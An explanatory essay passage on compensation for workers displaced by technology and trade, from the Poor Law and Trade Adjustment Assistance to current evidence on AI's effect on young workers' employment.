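Some displaced British workers received money under the Poor Law, which required each parish to support its poor. But parishes paid people according to need, whatever the cause. A weaver might get enough to feed his children, but the parish would not make up the rest of his lost earnings. A spinner whose husband could support the family might get nothing.

Parishes funded this relief through a tax on local property, so the winners generally did not pay for it. When mills in the Peak District took work from spinners in Suffolk, Suffolk ratepayers supported the spinners, while mill owners and cloth buyers elsewhere contributed nothing. The same thing happened in the wheat districts when cheap grain arrived later in the century, so in both cases places that had already lost income had to support the people who had lost most.

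The rules also discouraged people from moving to find work. A family usually had a right to relief only in the parish where it was legally settled, and another parish could send the family back if it asked for help. In 1834 Parliament overhauled the system to cut its cost and tried to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to receive support. Many northern parishes continued to help people at home, but the reform restricted relief just as handloom weaving entered its steepest decline and many weavers needed help most.

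Poor relief probably kept some displaced workers from starving. It was valuable insurance against destitution, but it paid them far less than they had lost.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

In 1962 the United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. According to the economist David Richardson, its goals were to ease the transition to new work, to "compensate injury" and to reduce political pressure for protection against imports.

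In its later form, TAA paid for up to three years of training and extended workers' unemployment benefits while they trained. Some older workers who took lower-paid jobs could instead receive part of the difference in wages. Workers qualified only if the Department of Labor certified that trade had caused their job losses, so those who had lost work to machines were not eligible.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did not reach many of the workers it was meant to help, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Some early recipients needed it less because they were only temporarily laid off and soon returned to their old jobs. In 1981 Congress cut the cash benefits, and the government began to enforce the rules more strictly. By 1982 only 30,000 people were receiving support. In 2022 Congress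 let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse.

TAA's effect on the workers it did reach is hard to measure, because those whose applications succeeded may have differed from those whose applications failed. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) got round this by using differences in leniency between the government investigators who decided the cases, since which investigator a group of workers got was close to random.

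Suppose that lenient investigators approve 80 of every 100 workers and strict ones approve 60, and that the workers assigned to lenient investigators later earn an average of $10,000 more. If approval is the only reason for the difference, the extra 20 approvals per 100 workers must account for all of it:

effect of approval = $10,000 ÷ 0.20 = $50,000 per worker

The 2022 version of Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, which covers 300,000 workers, found that approval for Trade Adjustment Assistance raised total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000. Approved workers were more likely to be in the labour force and earned more. The yearly advantage faded over the decade, so the programme seems to have sped up recovery more than it permanently raised pay.

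TAA substantially helped the workers who got it, but $50,000 is less than a quarter of The Hamilton Project's estimate of what a typical long-serving worker loses, and many displaced workers received nothing from the program. Other government payments, mainly pensions and health insurance, also rose in areas exposed to Chinese competition, but they replaced only a small part of the lost income. The United States therefore fully compensated very few displaced workers.

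### Whether the losers were treated fairly

A change can be worth making even if the government treats the people who lose by it badly. Britain was right to adopt the power loom if life was better with it than it would have been without it. Parliament may still have treated the weavers unfairly if it could have done more for them once the loom had arrived. Cheap cloth for later generations is relevant to whether the loom was worth having, but it does not explain why the weavers had to bear so much of the loss.

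One argument against compensation is that nobody has a right to keep their customers. Handloom weavers had themselves prospered when machines put spinners out of work, and they did not repay the spinners. Governments do not usually compensate a shopkeeper when a better shop opens next door, either. On this view, people accept occasional losses in return for living in an economy that keeps improving, and most of them gain over a lifetime.

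That bargain is fair only if the losses are spread around. They often fall on people who cannot easily bear them, such as older telephone operators and the lowest-paid Swedes in declining occupations. A weaver of 50 who had lost most of his income could not expect the next invention to restore it. Most weavers also had no vote, so it is hard to claim they had agreed to the bargain.

American factory workers had a different complaint. They could vote, and Congress had promised since 1962 to help people who lost their jobs to imports. Supporters of freer trade could point to that promise when arguing that the country as a whole would gain. If the promise helped win support for trade, the workers whom Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) never reached had a claim to help, even if not everyone who loses from economic change deserves compensation.

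Compensation is also hard to deliver. Officials must identify the losers, and a worker may not know whether a machine, imports or a bad manager closed the factory. Payments can also encourage people to stop working. Caliendo and colleagues estimate that disability benefits increased the number of manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese competition by about 50,000, because some people left work to claim the benefits.

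These costs could make full compensation impossible even when the gains are larger than the losses. In the invented example, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, the winners gain £20,800 and the weavers lose £17,100. If it costs the winners £1.25 to deliver each £1, repaying the weavers in full would cost about £21,300, more than the winners gained. But the winners could repay half of the loss for about £10,700 and keep almost as much for themselves, so the cost of full compensation is a weak reason for paying nothing.

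## What economists infer from these cases about artificial intelligence

Economists draw opposite conclusions about artificial intelligence (AI) from this history. Some take comfort from two centuries of false alarms about lasting unemployment, while others point to the handloom weavers as a warning. They disagree about which past case AI most resembles, and about whether people will still have work that machines cannot do more cheaply. Direct evidence covers only the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

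### Two centuries of false alarms

Mokyr and colleagues, like ITIF, argue that predictions of mass unemployment have a poor record. They are right about total employment in the long run. But using their argument as a forecast means assuming that cheaper production will keep creating tasks that employers need people to do.

Schneider and Vipond doubt that recent decades are a good guide to the effects of AI, since an economist in 1750 with excellent data on the recent past could not have predicted the next century. They think the Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent on a large enough scale, because its machines replaced human muscle and dexterity, and AI developers aim to replace human thinking. If so, the relevant evidence includes the decline of hand spinning. 60 years later, many parishes were still short of work for women. They also cite a poll in which 35 to 40 per cent of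 leading economists agreed that AI would increase long-term unemployment.

### Whether workers share the gains

According to MIT's summary of their article, Acemoglu and Johnson infer from the weavers' experience that workers will gain from AI only if it creates new tasks or raises demand in related industries, and if workers have enough bargaining and political power to claim a share of the gains.

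The historical evidence that displaced workers need new work is stronger than the evidence that they need political power. Spinning machines helped weavers for a time because they raised the demand for weaving. In Crafts's figures, British consumption wages rose by 30 per cent between 1830 and 1850, when most working men still could not vote. Unions had been legal since 1824, so workers were not powerless, but faster productivity growth probably helped them more. Bargaining power is also most useful to people who already have jobs and does little for those who are never hired.

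Johnson and Autor think AI could create good jobs for people without a degree. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, Johnson compares this to the rise of nurse practitioners, who advise many patients without having a medical degree. Autor mentions a study in which health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound used an AI tool to get high-quality images. Such jobs depend on the tools still requiring a person to operate them.

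### AI and the China shock

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, disagrees with some economists' fear that AI will do to office workers what Chinese imports did to factory workers. EIG's *AI versus the China Shock* compares the workers most exposed to AI with the 5 per cent of American workers, about 6 million people, whose industries faced the fastest growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. It measures exposure to AI using a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, which rated whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes. AI could do this for 90 per cent of the tasks in the jobs held by EIG's narrowest group of exposed workers, and for at least half of the tasks in those held by its broadest group.

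| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Most exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | Under 1% (narrowest) to 27% (broadest) |
| Share with an advanced degree | 6% | 18% (broadest) |
| Share in the top third of earners | About a third | Nearly two-thirds (narrowest), 43% (broadest) |
| Exposure of the ten worst-hit commuting zones | 5.8 times the average | 1.2 times the average |

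EIG concludes that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that coped well with Chinese competition. Low-paid workers in the industries most exposed to imports lost about 1.2 years' pay over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. Exposure to AI varies little between areas, so few towns should collapse suddenly, as some furniture towns did.

Education may protect people less from AI than it did from Chinese imports. A well-paid manager at a furniture company could move to a bank or a hospital, which had no Chinese competitors. If AI can do much of the work in banks, law firms and software companies at the same time, graduates will have fewer places to go. Kogan and colleagues found that new technology tended to hurt the best-paid people in an occupation most.

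An even spread is not very reassuring if a large share of workers is exposed. Suppose that the average commuting zone matches the national figures. The share of exposed workers in the ten worst-hit zones would then be:

Chinese imports: 5% × 5.8 = 29%

AI, broadest group: 27% × 1.2 = 32%

Even the average zone, at 27 per cent, would be almost as exposed to AI as the worst-hit zones were to Chinese imports. But exposure to AI is a much weaker sign of job loss than exposure to imports was. An occupation can survive when AI does half its tasks, and cheaper output can increase demand for the people who do the rest. The ratings may now be too low, though, because Eloundou and her co-authors made them with an early version of the AI model GPT-4, and AI has improved a great deal since.

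EIG acknowledges that its comparison would fail if AI displaced people much faster and in much larger numbers than Chinese imports did. It considers this unlikely, because data centres take time to build. It also argues that a central bank can do little for one failing town but can support spending when job losses are nationwide. The extra spending would help workers only if businesses needed people to produce what customers bought.

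### Speed and first jobs

Platypus Economics draws a more hopeful lesson from the bootmakers Vipond studied. Their trade changed completely without mass dismissals because young people went into other work. But Vipond warns that such a gentle adjustment may be much harder if AI brings change faster.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That would be a loss of about 13 per cent a year, faster than the 9 per cent a year in handloom weaving after 1831. But people usually leave entry-level jobs within a few years, so employers could make much of the cut by not replacing them. There might be few dismissals, and most of the loss would fall on people looking for a first job.

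Those people would be better off than a 50-year-old weaver if other careers were open to them. Many of the young women who missed out on switchboard jobs became secretaries. But the sons of American shoemakers, who also avoided a shrinking trade, ended up in worse-paid work than comparable sons elsewhere.

### If AI also does the new work

New tasks make up for lost ones only if people do them. Suppose that AI takes over work equal to 100 jobs and that new tasks appear equal to 120 jobs. Leaving other effects aside:

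people do all of the new tasks: 120 − 100 = 20 more jobs

people do half of the new tasks: 60 − 100 = 40 fewer jobs

Earlier machines could not do most new work. A power loom could weave cloth but not keep accounts or repair another loom. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Knowable Magazine that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task, might leave "few unique economic roles for human workers" and cause wages to fall sharply. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect would then be weak however many new tasks appeared, because AI could do those tasks too.

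AI might lower wages without causing unemployment. If AI can do an hour's work for £5, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than £5 for work of the same quality. People could keep their jobs by accepting that wage, much as the handloom weavers kept theirs until the 1830s by working for less.

Customers may still prefer a person for some kinds of work. Korinek's examples are psychotherapists, childcare workers and religious counsellors, although he offers them as a short-term answer. Such jobs would not necessarily pay well. In the areas that had lost factories to Chinese competition, most of the net gain in employment was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

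Scarce computing power could also preserve jobs. Even if AI were better than people at everything, its owners would use their limited computing power for the most valuable work and leave some of the rest to people. This protection would weaken as companies built more data centres.

Organisations may also be slow to change, as AT&T was in replacing its switchboards. AI could spread faster, because many office workers already do all their work on a computer, and EIG accepts that replacing one might be as simple as installing an AI agent. Slow adoption gives older workers time to retire, but it is less help to a 22-year-old who needs a career that will last 40 years.

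### Employment since ChatGPT

American unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). But hiring has stalled. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the figures for September and October. An ageing workforce and lower immigration help to explain why unemployment fell while hiring was so weak. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring too.

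Employment in occupations highly exposed to AI has not fallen overall. Nela Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that it grew by 0.1 per cent in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1 per cent in the least exposed occupations. Richardson is chief economist at ADP, a payroll company whose records also provided the best-known evidence that AI is harming young workers.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first published that evidence in August 2025. They reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Their latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month up to June 2026, and uses a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment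 at these ages had fallen by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the others:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Total employment among young people fell by only about 2 per cent, although it grew in every older age group. The 19 per cent figure is a gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of young people's jobs that have disappeared. Someone who becomes a care worker instead of a programmer adds to the gap twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other.

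### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

Employers have mainly cut hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs, whether they resigned or lost them, has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Most people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 were also over 25 by June 2026. The shortfall is therefore mostly a difference between one set of young workers and the next, as it was in Vipond's counts of young bootmakers.

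Government records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US Census Bureau data that match workers to employers and measured exposure to AI by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

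Researchers disagree about who is having trouble finding work. Kaymak (2026), in the Cleveland Fed article *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because unemployed people are taking longer to find a job, rather than because more people are losing one. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, from the Dallas Fed, attributes the fall in young people's employment mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce. Both could be right, since one explains unemployment and the other employment. There is also suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers in California, from a 2026 study by Hyman and co-authors that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite.

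### Whether AI is the cause

The three economists say in their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. When they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 percentage points to nine. In a second sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 to six and is no longer clearly different from zero. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI, but if AI weakened it, this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

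The best evidence that AI has contributed to falling employment among young people comes from differences in how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations in which people mostly hand over whole tasks to AI from those in which they mostly use it as an aid. Young people's employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, and the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

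Something besides AI is affecting young women's employment. Over the past year, it fell by 5.4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, but also by 3.6 per cent in the least exposed fifth, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab figures updated in October 2026. Young men's employment fell by 3.1 per cent in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1 per cent in the least exposed.

The share of junior staff can fall without junior jobs disappearing. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 154 million employment records from 41 countries to study the foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI. The junior share fell compared with similar branches of other companies, but mostly because the branches employed more senior staff. Young people could still have lost work at competing firms, but those losses would not be measured as an effect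 of adoption.

Recent graduates are not clearly more likely to be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant. If AI was already reducing hiring in 2023, however, the earlier summers include some of its effect and are a poor baseline. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a shop also counts as employed, so measuring what such people have lost will require records that follow them for years.
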